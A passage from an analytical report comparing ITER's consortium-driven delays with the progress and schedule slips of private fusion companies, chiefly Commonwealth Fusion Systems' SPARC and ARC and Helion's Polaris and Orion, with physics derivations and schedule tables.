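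His successor, Bernard Bigot, got it. He took over in March 2015 with an action plan that responded to Madia's findings, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. A new Executive Project Board brought together the heads of the seven domestic agencies and ITER's central team to settle problems directly. The deputies no longer represented the agencies, which simplified decisions inside the central team, according to American Security Project's *The ITER Council Convened on France in June*. A reserve fund let the director-general pay for design changes, which gave the agencies less reason to resist them.

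These reforms addressed real faults, but they didn't keep the project on schedule. Project leaders warned in 2020 that ITER would miss its 2025 date for first plasma, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*. The pandemic had begun by then, but ITER had not yet discovered the corroded cooling pipes, and the regulator had not yet refused to allow welding. In 2023 the public still had no new official date, and ITER's spokesman said there couldn't be one until managers had revised the baseline and the Council had approved it. Scientific American had to rely on documents from a lawsuit to report that the project expected years of further delay.

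Bigot died in 2022 and was succeeded by Pietro Barabaschi, a former acting director of Fusion for Energy. Barabaschi describes a second round of reforms, in which managers reorganized the staff, revised major contracts and worked to regain the regulator's trust. They used the long repair period to check the assembly instructions and ordered a second machine for tilting coils upright, so crews could prepare two at once. They also built a facility to test some of the magnet coils at low temperature before installing them. The first two modules after the repairs took about seven months each instead of 18, and the project completed 30% more work in 2024 than in any previous year.

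Barabaschi is describing the results of his own management, but the number of modules now in the pit supports his account. The members achieved this improvement without amending the treaty.

### Sorting the delays by cause

None of the reviews estimates how many years of delay each cause added, so the table is a judgment based on the evidence above and the history of the defects.

| Delay | Main cause | Contributing cause | Likely with a single owner? |
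|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign after 2007 | Novelty and scale | Poor management | Yes |
| Keeping an unrealistic 2010 schedule | Poor management | Consortium rules | Possibly, but easier to correct |
| Disputes over design changes | Consortium rules | Poor management | Less likely |
| Members' limits on annual spending | Consortium rules | None clear | Possibly |
| Misshapen vessel sectors | Novelty and scale | Poor management | Probably |
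| Corroded cooling pipes | Poor management | Novelty and scale | Probably |
| Regulator's hold on welding | Nuclear licensing | Poor management | Yes, in France |
| Factory closures in the pandemic | Outside shocks | None clear | Yes |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The corroded pipes are classed as poor management because chlorine was already well known to damage stainless steel, and better checks on the surface treatment should have caught the problem. The regulator's hold was partly due to the misshapen sectors, so they caused some of that delay. Governments were also partly responsible for the redesign after 2007, because they promised a date before they had a finished design.

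The timing of the delays is stronger evidence that the consortium was responsible than the number of rows is. D-T operation has slipped by 12 years since the 2010 baseline. Eight of those years were already in the 2016 schedule, which came before the pandemic, the discovery of the two defects and the regulator's hold, and at a time when outside reviewers were criticizing slow decisions and weak management.

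However, bad governance may have caused only part of the eight-year delay. Part of the delay corrected the 2010 schedule, which ITER could never have met. The new schedule was also slower than engineering alone required, because the Council asked Bigot to allow for the members' known constraints. The consortium probably caused some years of the delay before 2016 and a smaller part of the delay since then, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

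### Would a single owner have done better?

Critics can argue that the table understates the consortium's role, because its rules made poor management harder to correct. A company's board can dismiss a failing chief executive by majority vote, but ITER's Council needed all seven members to agree on a replacement, and it went through three critical assessments before it acted. Nationality also affected other appointments. Motojima complained that he could not always choose the best-qualified people for senior posts. Robert Iotti, the Council's chairman in 2014, replied in Physics Today that Motojima had the power to do so but did not always resist the political pressure on him.

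This argument is persuasive for the years up to 2015 because it explains why faults that reviewers identified in 2009 were still there in 2013. The difficulty of fusion does not explain that.

Defenders of the consortium reply that a single owner might have cancelled ITER, and the project's history offers some support for this. The United States left in 1999 because Congress thought the design too large, too expensive and technically unsound. The remaining partners continued with a smaller machine that they expected to cost about $5 billion, and the United States rejoined in 2003. A purely American project might have ended in 1999. But a sole owner might instead have continued with a smaller design, and the United States may have found it easier to leave because it knew the others would continue.

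American support was in doubt again in 2014, when Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to cut that year's proposed $150 million for ITER from the budget. Payment in kind probably helped ITER survive, because much of what members spend on it goes to their own manufacturers and laboratories. The treaty also makes leaving expensive. Since October 2017 any member except the EU has been free to withdraw, but it would still owe its full contribution to construction, as GAO explains. This rule also reduces the pressure on ITER to perform, because members would save so little by leaving that their threats to do so are less credible.

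It also makes the members depend on one another. Russia still supplies divertor parts and microwave heating equipment despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian technology as a dilemma. A single owner could also have trouble with a foreign supplier, but would be freer to choose another.

The recent progress in assembly is the best evidence that the treaty does not slow down all of ITER's work. The project now does more work in a year under the same rules it had in 2013. But those rules should matter least during assembly, because the members have finished all the large magnets and vessel sectors, and the ITER Organization directs the work on a single site. Most of the disputes between agencies arose earlier, over designs and manufacturing contracts, so a critic of the consortium could have predicted the same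 improvement.

The equipment that manufacturers have yet to make is a better test. ITER originally divided its gyrotron order among Europe, India, Japan and Russia. The new plan requires many more gyrotrons, and Barabaschi reports that ITER is ordering the additional ones only from Japan and Russia, which have already delivered their first units. This avoids starting production in more places but makes ITER more dependent on two members.

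## Commonwealth Fusion Systems and SPARC: a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets

Commonwealth Fusion Systems grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. Its tokamak SPARC, now under construction in Devens, Massachusetts, should reach about the same Q as ITER with a plasma roughly one fortieth the size. The company can attempt this because its magnets produce a field more than twice as strong as ITER's.

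### Why a stronger field allows a smaller machine

A magnetic field presses on a plasma much as the wall of a tank presses on a gas. Physicists call the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the field's pressure beta (β):

β = p / (B² / 2μ₀)

Here p is the plasma pressure, B is the field strength in tesla and μ₀ is a physical constant. A plasma becomes unstable if beta is too high, so a tokamak needs a stronger field to hold more pressure.

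Fusion power depends on that pressure. If a cubic metre contains n fuel nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, it produces

fusion power density = ¼ n² × reactivity × energy per reaction

The reactivity measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, it rises with about the square of the temperature T, so power density is proportional to n²T². Pressure is proportional to n × T, so power density is proportional to the square of the pressure. Replacing the pressure with β × B²/2μ₀ gives

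fusion power density ∝ β² × B⁴

The magnetic field at the center of the plasma is 12.2 tesla in SPARC and 5.3 tesla in ITER. At equal beta (the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure), the stronger field alone would make SPARC's power density (12.2/5.3)⁴, or about 28, times ITER's.

The planned difference is smaller, a factor of about 11. *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020) gives SPARC about 7 MW of fusion power per cubic metre. The dimensions in the paper imply that ITER's plasma fills about 800 cubic metres, so its 500 MW is about 0.6 MW per cubic metre.

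The main reason is that SPARC would run at a lower beta than ITER, only 1.2%. *SPARC Tokamak Error Field Expectations and Physics-Based Correction Coil Design* (2026) confirms the difference using a form of beta that adjusts for each machine's size and current. If beta explained the whole gap, SPARC's would be about 0.63 times ITER's, because 28 × 0.63² ≈ 11. Differences in temperature and fuel purity also contribute. SPARC's designers chose to run below the power the field allows. Creely and colleagues calculate that the machine could produce more than 250 MW at a Q of about 10, but the extra neutrons would probably overheat the magnets. The low beta also keeps the plasma well away from its stability limits.

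A high power density is of little use if the plasma loses its heat too quickly. To predict the energy confinement time, SPARC's designers used a rule that physicists fitted to results from many tokamaks. Leaving out the plasma's shape and the mass of its ions, it is

confinement time ∝ current^0.93 × field^0.15 × density^0.41 × heating power^−0.69 × radius^1.97

The plasma's current and size matter a great deal here, while the field hardly matters directly. But too large a current makes a plasma twist and become unstable, and the safe limit rises in proportion to the field. SPARC can carry 8.7 million amperes. With ITER's field, a machine of the same size could carry only about 3.8 million at the same margin of safety. In *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) conclude that current is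 the most direct way to improve performance and that a strong field is needed mainly to keep a high current stable. They show that this is consistent with the fourth-power rule.

ITER's designers understood the advantages of a strong field but did not have the magnets for it. Their superconductor, niobium-tin, works in practice up to about 13 tesla. The field weakens away from the coil, so 13 tesla at the coil leaves only 5 or 6 at the plasma's centre. Creely and colleagues calculate that, with that field, a Q of 10 requires a ring with a radius of about 6 metres, compared with 1.85 for SPARC. The consortium is therefore not to blame for ITER's size.

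### The magnets and their tests

SPARC's magnets use a high-temperature superconductor called REBCO (rare-earth barium copper oxide), made as a thin tape. Researchers discovered it in 1987, but manufacturers have only recently been able to make enough of it for large magnets. It carries current without resistance in fields above 20 tesla. It also works at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, compared with about 4 for ITER's magnets, and can absorb more heat before it fails.

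Nobody had built a large magnet from REBCO when the company started, so it joined MIT in making a model of one of SPARC's main coils. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (Hartwig, Vieira and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and tests. The team soldered stacks of tape into spiral grooves in steel plates and bolted 16 plates together. Cold helium flowed through channels on the other side of each plate. Unusually, the coil had no electrical insulation between its turns, which made it simpler to build and let current flow around a damaged spot through the surrounding metal.

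| | Model coil, 2021 | One SPARC coil, 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.9 × 2.9 m | 3.0 × 4.3 m |
| Mass | 10 tonnes | 18 tonnes |
| Length of tape | 270 km | 270 km |
| Current | 40,500 amperes | 31,300 amperes |
| Highest field at the conductor | 20.1 tesla | 23 tesla |
| Stored energy | 110 megajoules | 316 megajoules |

In the first test campaign, in August and September 2021, the team raised the current in stages and reached 20.1 tesla after about 65 hours. The steel case withstood a stress of almost one gigapascal, and the joints and cooling worked as designed. The test gave the company the main result it needed. According to the company's chief science officer, its critics had generally accepted that SPARC could pass a Q of 1 if the magnets worked.

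The second campaign tested what happens in a quench, a failure in which part of a magnet's superconductor warms up and begins to resist the current, which heats it further. An insulated magnet normally has a system that detects a quench and drains the energy into external equipment. The company hoped that its uninsulated coils could avoid damage by spreading the energy quickly and evenly through the metal.

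In October the team deliberately broke the circuit at 31,500 amperes, close to the current in a SPARC coil. The current jumped from plate to plate within about three seconds, as the simulations had predicted, but the heat spread unevenly, burning a small area at one of the coil's tight corners and damaging several plates. Hartwig and colleagues found no manufacturing fault when they took the coil apart. They blamed its tight corners, which they had chosen in order to reach 20 tesla in a small coil.

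Several of the team's simulations had predicted damage there, although they differed on the details. SPARC's coils have gentler curves and a lower current density, which should help, but each stores almost three times as much energy as the model coil. The team used the results to redesign the coils but left the description of the new design to later publications. The evidence for the magnets is therefore weakest on self-protection.

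The central solenoid, which drives the plasma's current, needs a different design because its field must change within seconds, and an uninsulated coil takes hours to charge. Commonwealth Fusion Systems therefore uses insulated REBCO cables. In tests in 2018 and 2019, these cables lost less than 5% of their capacity after 2,000 cycles under a load of 382 kilonewtons per metre, about half the load on the main coils. In 2024 the company tested a model of the solenoid, and it counts that test as proof that its pulsed magnets work.

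By August 2026 the company had also tested 13 production versions of the main coils, out of the 18 that SPARC needs. Robert Davis, one of its engineers, had worried that the coils would differ from one another, but said they turned out to be "basically the same thing". This is the company's account of its own tests, but making 13 similar coils is good evidence that it can manufacture them as well as design them. Coil tests cannot show how the full ring will behave when each coil pulls on its neighbors and neutrons heat them all.

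### How much energy SPARC should produce

Creely and colleagues predict that SPARC will produce 140 MW of fusion power at a Q of 11, assuming the plasma enters H-mode, a state in which an insulating layer forms at its edge. Plasmas enter H-mode only when enough heating power flows through the edge. Otherwise they stay in L-mode, which holds heat less well.

| Scenario | Fusion power | Q |
|---|---|---|
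| Full field, H-mode | 140 MW | 11 |
| Full field, H-mode, confinement 30% worse | Not stated | Above 2 |
| Full field, L-mode | 55 MW | 2.2 |
| Reduced field (8 tesla), H-mode | 17 MW | 1.6 |

The second row is the pessimistic case, with a confinement time two standard deviations below the average in the international data. More detailed plasma simulations gave a Q of about 9 for the main scenario, close to the simpler estimate. The company's official target is a Q above 2, which leaves a wide margin.

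The margin has to be wide because Q is very sensitive to confinement. Better confinement makes the plasma hotter, so it produces more fusion power, heats itself more and needs less outside heating. Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of model uncertainty on SPARC operating scenario predictions with empirical modeling*, found that a 15% change in confinement time, about the typical error of the standard rule for predicting it, could move SPARC's Q from 4 to ignition.

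Saltzman and colleagues, who work at MIT and the company, also estimated SPARC's chances of meeting its target. They varied ten uncertain quantities together, including confinement, the H-mode threshold and the amount of impurities. In 58% of cases, at least one combination of density and temperature gave a Q above 2 with the 25 MW of heating available. This looks much worse than the 2020 forecast, mainly because Creely and colleagues tested poor confinement separately from the other problems. A plasma that fails to enter H-mode will usually miss the target even if everything else goes well. Lowering the average H-mode threshold by 30% increased the success rate to 85%, while raising it by 30% reduced the rate to 29%.

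The 58% is not an estimate of the chance that SPARC will ever succeed. The study assumed that the ten uncertainties were independent, which is unlikely, and operators may find solutions that the model left out. Passing a Q of 1 would also be easier than passing 2.

Butt and colleagues at Princeton and Ghent raise a different concern, that tokamaks with metal walls tend to hold heat less well than those with carbon walls. If SPARC behaves like other metal-walled machines, its confinement time would be 0.52 seconds instead of the predicted 0.77, and its triple product would be half as large. That estimate rests on only a few machines, and the team prefers simpler rules that give 0.58 to 0.68 seconds. The 0.52-second figure is close to the 2020 paper's pessimistic case, in which SPARC still reaches a Q above 2. To recover a Q of 11, operators would need to raise the current to between 9.6 and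 11.2 million amperes, and the upper end would bring the plasma close to instability.

The company has two main routes to a Q of 1, one at full field in L-mode and the other at a weaker field in H-mode. The first doesn't require crossing the H-mode threshold, but Butt and colleagues point to simulations in which it succeeds only if the edge of the plasma is unusually hot and dense. Because it has two routes, SPARC will probably pass a Q of 1 if its magnets and heating systems work as planned, but the forecast Q of 11 is much less certain.

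### What SPARC owes to ITER and other public research

The confinement rule behind this forecast came from ITER's physics groups, which pooled measurements from tokamaks around the world. SPARC's designers also predicted its performance with the same basic method that ITER's designers had used.

They then used ITER's database to check their design. Tokamak plasmas of different sizes should behave alike if certain ratios match, such as the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic field or the width of the particles' orbits relative to the machine. Creely and colleagues found 25 JET experiments that nearly matched SPARC on most of these ratios. SPARC therefore needs less extrapolation than ITER, whose particle orbits will be narrower relative to the machine than in any existing tokamak. The main exception is heating by alpha particles, whose effects in SPARC can't be predicted from JET's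 results because JET never had a burning plasma.

Public money also paid for much of the earlier work on strong magnetic fields. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces the company's approach to Alcator C-Mod, an MIT machine that reached its record performance in September 2016. The model-coil team later used C-Mod's hall and power supply. Cambridge University Press' *JPP Special Issue* (2020), which introduced SPARC's physics papers, credits progress "achieved collectively by the world's fusion programs".

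If SPARC overtakes ITER, it will therefore do so partly with knowledge that ITER's members produced together. This complicates the case against international projects, because the governments that were slow to build a machine together cooperated well when they shared data.

### The schedule since 2018

In 2020 the company planned to start operating SPARC in 2025, seven years after design work began. It expected to spend three years on design and magnet development and four on building and commissioning the machine. Creely and colleagues called this schedule "intentionally aggressive" but noted that TFTR had taken seven years and JET nine.

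| Date of estimate | Start of operation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2025 |
| March 2024 | 2026 |
| January 2026 | 2027 |
| August 2026 | "In coming months" |

The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in August 2026 that SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That figure is a poor guide to the time remaining, because the remaining work includes getting the magnets, cooling, heating and control systems to work together for the first time.

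If SPARC makes its first plasma in 2027, its slip ratio will be (2027 − 2018) / (2025 − 2018), or about 1.3. If it starts operating before the end of 2026, the ratio will be 1.1. When the company raised $863 million in August 2025, it expected SPARC to pass a Q of 1 in 2027. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* puts that milestone at the end of the first experimental campaign, so a first plasma in 2027 would leave little time to reach it that year. The 2020 plan gave no year for passing a Q of 1, so we can't calculate a slip ratio for that milestone.

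SPARC's ratio of 1.3 matches ITER's at the same age. In 2014, eight years after the members signed the ITER Agreement, the official date for first plasma had moved from 2016 to 2019. ITER's ratio for first plasma is now 2.8, but ITER has had more time to slip. SPARC's date is more believable than ITER's was in 2014, because the company has already built most of the machine, while ITER was still at an early stage of construction.

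The model-coil program shows how a single owner can save time. The company had raised a fixed sum and promised investors results on fixed dates, so the team chose suppliers mainly for speed and made many major parts itself. No suitable test facility would be ready in time, so the team built one at MIT. It also accepted more technical risk to reduce the number of development rounds. The program was shut down for about two months during the pandemic and finished testing in October 2021, four months late. ITER's comparable coil program began in 1992 and finished its test in 2001, but the EU ran it alone, so ITER's seven-member structure does not explain the difference.

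The 2021 test quickly led to a $1.8 billion funding round, and the company raised another $1 billion in August 2026. It has now raised $4 billion, or about 30% of all the capital that fusion companies have attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the rough €51 billion estimate for building ITER. The money also has to pay for work on a power plant, so SPARC itself has cost less than $4 billion so far, though it is not yet finished.

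### Objections to a compact tokamak

SPARC's small size makes its exhaust heat harder to handle, because the machine has less wall to absorb it. Creely and colleagues consider this one of SPARC's most difficult challenges. The heat is expected to leave the plasma in a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, with a flow of up to 10 gigawatts per square metre along the field lines. SPARC's magnets will sweep this layer back and forth across the divertor so that no spot takes the full heat for long. Operators can also inject argon or neon, which radiates some of the heat over a wider area.

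But some of that gas will leak into the center and dilute the fuel. In Saltzman and colleagues' model, SPARC's chance of reaching its energy target was 23% when argon was twice as concentrated at the edge as in the center, and 76% when it was ten times as concentrated. Poor control of the exhaust could therefore keep SPARC from reaching that target as well as damage its walls.

H-mode adds sudden bursts of heat from the plasma's edge. *The separatrix operational space of next-step fusion experiments* (2024) describes two remedies. SPARC could use its correction coils to suppress the bursts, or run with a denser edge that releases heat in a steadier stream. The second option should be available over a broad range of conditions, according to the paper, which bases this on measurements from a German tokamak of similar size but with a much weaker field.

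SPARC's large current also makes disruptions more dangerous. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and current, which can melt surfaces and put great force on the vessel. It can also create a beam of very fast electrons that damages the wall. Engineers are designing SPARC's structure to withstand the forces, and the machine will test a coil meant to scatter the electrons before they form a beam. Disruptions would be a bigger problem for a power plant, which has to keep running, than for an experiment that can stop for repairs.

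A compact machine also has less room to shield its magnets from neutrons. SPARC has shielding inside the vessel's double wall and between the vessel and the coils, and REBCO tolerates heating better than older superconductors. Even so, the coils limit SPARC to 140 MW for ten seconds. Besides heating the coils, neutrons gradually damage the superconductor. SPARC will run too briefly to show how well magnets withstand years of this damage.

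The company makes a good case that SPARC's ten-second pulses, which critics call too short, are long enough to teach physicists much about the plasma. Ten seconds is about 13 times SPARC's predicted confinement time, and simulations show the current settling into a stable pattern after about five seconds. A small plasma changes faster than a large one, so SPARC does not need pulses as long as ITER's to reach a steady state. Studying wall erosion and tritium build-up would still require longer tests.

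SPARC will not breed tritium, so the technology for doing so has to be developed elsewhere. In July 2026 the company became the first foreign partner in LIBRTI, a British government program to develop tritium breeding (Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026)). The partnership may help, but breeding would still need to be tested in a working tokamak. A tritium shortage would stop a power plant, but it would not stop SPARC from overtaking ITER on Q, because SPARC's pulses use very little tritium.

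### ARC, the planned power plant

The company plans to build that plant, ARC, in Chesterfield County, Virginia, and to deliver electricity in the early 2030s. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy power from it. In June 2026 the *Journal of Plasma Physics* published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of the plant. About two thirds of their 58 authors are from outside the company.

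Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* describes a design with a radius of 4.6 metres, a field of 11.4 tesla and a current of 12 million amperes. ARC would produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, enough for 400 megawatts of net electricity, in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses. Most of the increase over SPARC would come from ARC's larger plasma, which would have roughly ten times the volume.

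The papers show that a plant like this is consistent with current models of the plasma. About 100 detailed supercomputer simulations support the power estimate. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) reports predictions of about 900 to 1,300 MW, with the more detailed models generally at the lower end. At 900 MW, ARC would probably miss its electricity target, because the plant's own equipment would still need much of the power.

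The ARC design has become more cautious. A 2023 version, in *ARC Physics Basis Status*, had a radius of 4.08 metres and assumed that confinement would match the standard rule. *ARC Physics Basis Overview* assumes only 90% of that level for the same 400 MW, and its plasma is about 40% larger. These changes make the forecast more credible, but a larger machine will probably cost more and take longer to build.

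Confinement could still be worse than the company assumes. Butt and colleagues estimated confinement in a metal-walled SPARC at 69% to 88% of what the standard rule predicts, below the 90% the company assumes for ARC. They also compared the fusion power of several tokamaks with their currents and concluded that a gigawatt would require at least 20 million amperes, far more than ARC's 12 million. That comparison is crude because it uses only current and covers only a few machines. The company's models include much more physics, but nobody has tested them in a plasma like ARC's.

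SPARC can test only part of that physics. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) puts ARC's Q at about 50, so alpha particles would supply 91% of its plasma's heat. In SPARC, they would supply 69% at a Q of 11 and 29% at a Q of 2. Alpha particles may reduce the turbulence that carries heat out of the plasma, but they may drive new instabilities. If SPARC reaches only a low Q, the company will learn much less about how alpha particles behave in ARC.

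Exhaust will also be harder to handle in ARC than in SPARC because ARC's pulses last 90 times as long. *Core-edge integrated modeling of ARC* (2026) explains that a power plant needs a layer of cooler gas between the plasma and the divertor to keep the divertor from eroding and melting. The company plans to try this in SPARC, which has a similar divertor and the same kinds of control coils.

Commonwealth also expects ARC to survive about one disruption a day and restart quickly. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) proposes injecting gas to spread the heat and, optionally, adding a special coil to protect against fast electrons. Each disruption could melt a thin layer of the wall, so the company is designing the vacuum vessel to be replaceable. How often the vessel needs replacing will largely determine how much electricity ARC can sell.

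The five papers mostly leave out engineering, including the system that would have to breed ARC's tritium. Without that system, the plant would soon run out of fuel.

Timing is another difficulty. If SPARC starts in 2027 and ARC is to deliver power in the early 2030s, the company will have to begin building ARC before it has studied many of SPARC's results. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) warns against relying too heavily on past experiments, none of which sustained its own heat, and discusses what the company should learn from SPARC before it settles ARC's design. The company intends to finalize the exhaust system late, after SPARC has tested it. Poor confinement would be much harder to adjust to, because the remedy would be a larger machine or a higher current, and the company must choose the size and current before it orders the main magnets.

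## Other private fusion companies and their deadlines

SPARC has slipped less than ITER, but one company isn't enough evidence that private ownership is the reason. If it were, other private companies should also be doing well, but most are still far behind the public machines of the 1990s. Helion, which made the industry's earliest promise to sell electricity, has missed its own deadlines about as badly as ITER has.

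### How Helion plans to make electricity

Helion started in 2013 and is based in Everett, Washington. Its machines run in short pulses and have no steam turbine. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes the sequence. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma at each end of a long tube. This kind of ring, a field-reversed configuration (FRC), holds itself together much as a smoke ring does, so it needs fewer external magnets than a tokamak. The machine fires the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres per hour. The collision merges and heats them, and magnets then squeeze the plasma until it fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, which recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

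The attraction is that most of the energy put into a pulse should come back. Fusion then only has to replace what the machine loses, so a plant could produce net electricity at a Q below 1, as Helion's chief executive, Kirtley (2025), argues in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*. The break-even formula for a plant with no load except heating supports this. If heating and recovery are both 95% efficient,

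0.95 × 0.95 × (Q + 1) = 1

and Q is only about 0.11, compared with 2.6 at the efficiencies typical of magnetic machines.

However, the formula assumes that the machine can turn all of the fusion energy into electricity. With D-T fuel, four fifths of that energy leaves with the neutrons, which do not push on the field. Counting only the fifth carried by the alpha particles replaces Q with Q/5 in the formula, so the required Q is five times as high. The table assumes 95% efficient heating throughout.

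| Energy recovered | Q needed if all fusion energy counts | Q needed with D-T and no turbine |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 85% | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Helion claims it can recover electricity at more than 95% efficiency, and it estimates from its models that it can convert more than 85% of the plasma's energy into useful electricity. At 85% rather than 95%, a D-T machine would need a Q above 1.

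This is why Helion eventually wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, a reaction that releases its energy in charged particles. But that fuel needs a temperature of about 200 million °C, and helium-3 is extremely scarce. Helion plans to make its own helium-3, partly from tritium, which slowly decays into it. Until then, it will use fuel mixtures that include tritium, according to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*.

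### What Polaris has shown

Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, is 19 metres long and began operating at the end of 2024. In January 2026 it became the first privately built machine to fuse D-T fuel. Helion (2026) announced the result in February, along with a plasma temperature of 150 million °C, up from 100 million °C in its previous prototype, Trenta. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed some of the diagnostic data and said he saw evidence of both the D-T fusion and the temperature.

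The plasma temperature Helion announced is high enough for a D-T plant, though TFTR's ions were about three times as hot in the 1990s. Helion did not publish the plasma's density, its confinement time or the amount of fusion energy in the announcement, so outsiders cannot calculate the triple product or Q.

Older figures give some idea of the distance left. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of a US government funding program, lists results that Helion gave independent reviewers in 2018. An earlier device had reached 8 × 10²² ions per cubic metre in a field of 8 tesla, with an energy confinement time of 40 microseconds. The plasma's pressure cannot be much higher than the field's, so

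density × (ion temperature + electron temperature) ≤ B² / 2μ₀

At 8 tesla and that density, the two temperatures can add up to only about 2 keV. The triple product was therefore at most about 6 × 10¹⁸, one seventieth of the idealized threshold for breakeven. The later Trenta was hotter, but *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a paper on the physics of Helion's program, still says its fusion performance needs to improve before the technology is viable.

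Under the same limit, at its design field of 15 tesla and 150 million °C, Polaris would need to hold its heat for about 1.6 milliseconds to reach a Q of 1 if its ions and electrons were equally hot. If the electrons stayed cold, 0.4 milliseconds would be enough, because cold electrons exert little pressure. The field could then hold twice as many ions, which would produce four times as much fusion power. These are rough estimates, and larger plasmas usually hold heat longer. But Helion's pulses last less than a millisecond, so it matters whether the electrons stay cold.

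Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, thinks they will not. In February 2026 his group argued in the *Journal of Fusion Energy* that ordinary collisions would pass heat from the ions to the electrons, making Helion's requirements "much more demanding" than its own analysis suggests. Helion replies that each pulse ends before this heat transfer matters. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser, for *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026), that the company's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but acknowledged that he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general.

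John Slough, whose research led to Helion, has since split with the company and objects to an earlier step. He expects the violent collision to make the plasma unstable and destroy the magnetic field that holds it together. Kirtley answers that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities do not have time to grow. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on its plasmas. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that this makes the company's progress hard to assess. The critics have published their calculations, so on present evidence they have the better case.

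### The Microsoft contract and Helion's moving dates

In 2023 Helion signed the first contract to sell fusion power. It agreed to open a plant by 2028 and supply Microsoft with 50 MW by 2029, or face financial penalties. The plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington. In February 2026 Kirtley told Fortune (2026) that Helion was still on schedule to send its first electricity to the grid in 2028.

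That summer Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW in 2028. Neuhauser reported this in September and put full power in 2029 or 2030. He also found that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year on the site, without defining the term. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, which may not mean delivering power.

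The delay to full power may be small, because the contract always allowed until 2029. Helion has moved further from its original goal for Polaris. In 2021 it expected the machine to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson still expected electricity that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). Helion has since dropped the word "net", saying the term was unclear and did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose. It now wants to show that some fusion energy reached the capacitors as electricity, which Polaris could do while consuming far more than it produced.

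Helion's first promises were bolder still. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reproduces a list, compiled by an online critic, of press reports from 2014 onward. They include profitable fusion energy in 2019 and a 50 MW pilot plant by the same year. This is second-hand evidence, but if it is right, Helion's slip ratio for a first power plant is

(2028 − 2013) / (2019 − 2013) = 2.5

even if Orion opens on time. Counting to full power in 2030 makes it 2.8, the same as ITER's ratio for first plasma. Helion has an excuse that ITER lacks, since it raised most of its $1.5 billion after those early dates had passed. But it had money when it set the 2024 date for Polaris, and missed that too.

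Orion's final design is also still open. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* describes a machine one eighth the size of Polaris that Helion planned to start by the end of summer 2026. That would leave about two years to use its results in Orion. Building the plant while still designing the reactor could save time, but it would waste money if the physics doesn't work.

Investors do not seem to have been put off. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to a funding round, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

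### Five more companies

TAE Technologies, a Californian company, was founded in 1998, before the ITER Agreement was signed. It also uses FRCs, but sustains them with particle beams instead of smashing them together. It has held stable plasmas for up to 40 milliseconds. Its best triple product in the figures collected by Wurzel and Hsu is 2.3 × 10¹⁷, about one two-thousandth of the idealized breakeven threshold. In 2019 its chief executive predicted a commercial reactor within five years. By July 2025 the company was planning a proof of concept before 2030 and a pilot plant in the early 2030s, according to *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025). A plant in 2031 would come 33 years after TAE's founding, the same length of time ITER now expects between the signing of its treaty and D-T operation.

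General Fusion, a Canadian company founded in 2002, wants to heat a plasma by crushing it inside a collapsing metal wall. In the best of its tests with explosives, compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. Density rose almost 200-fold at the peak, while the ions warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. The company planned a demonstration plant in England for 2025 but never built it. In 2023 it announced a smaller machine, LM26, named for the year it hoped to reach the conditions for breakeven. It ran short of money in 2025 and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It has since joined the Nasdaq with $150 million in new funding and expects to complete the program in 2028, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

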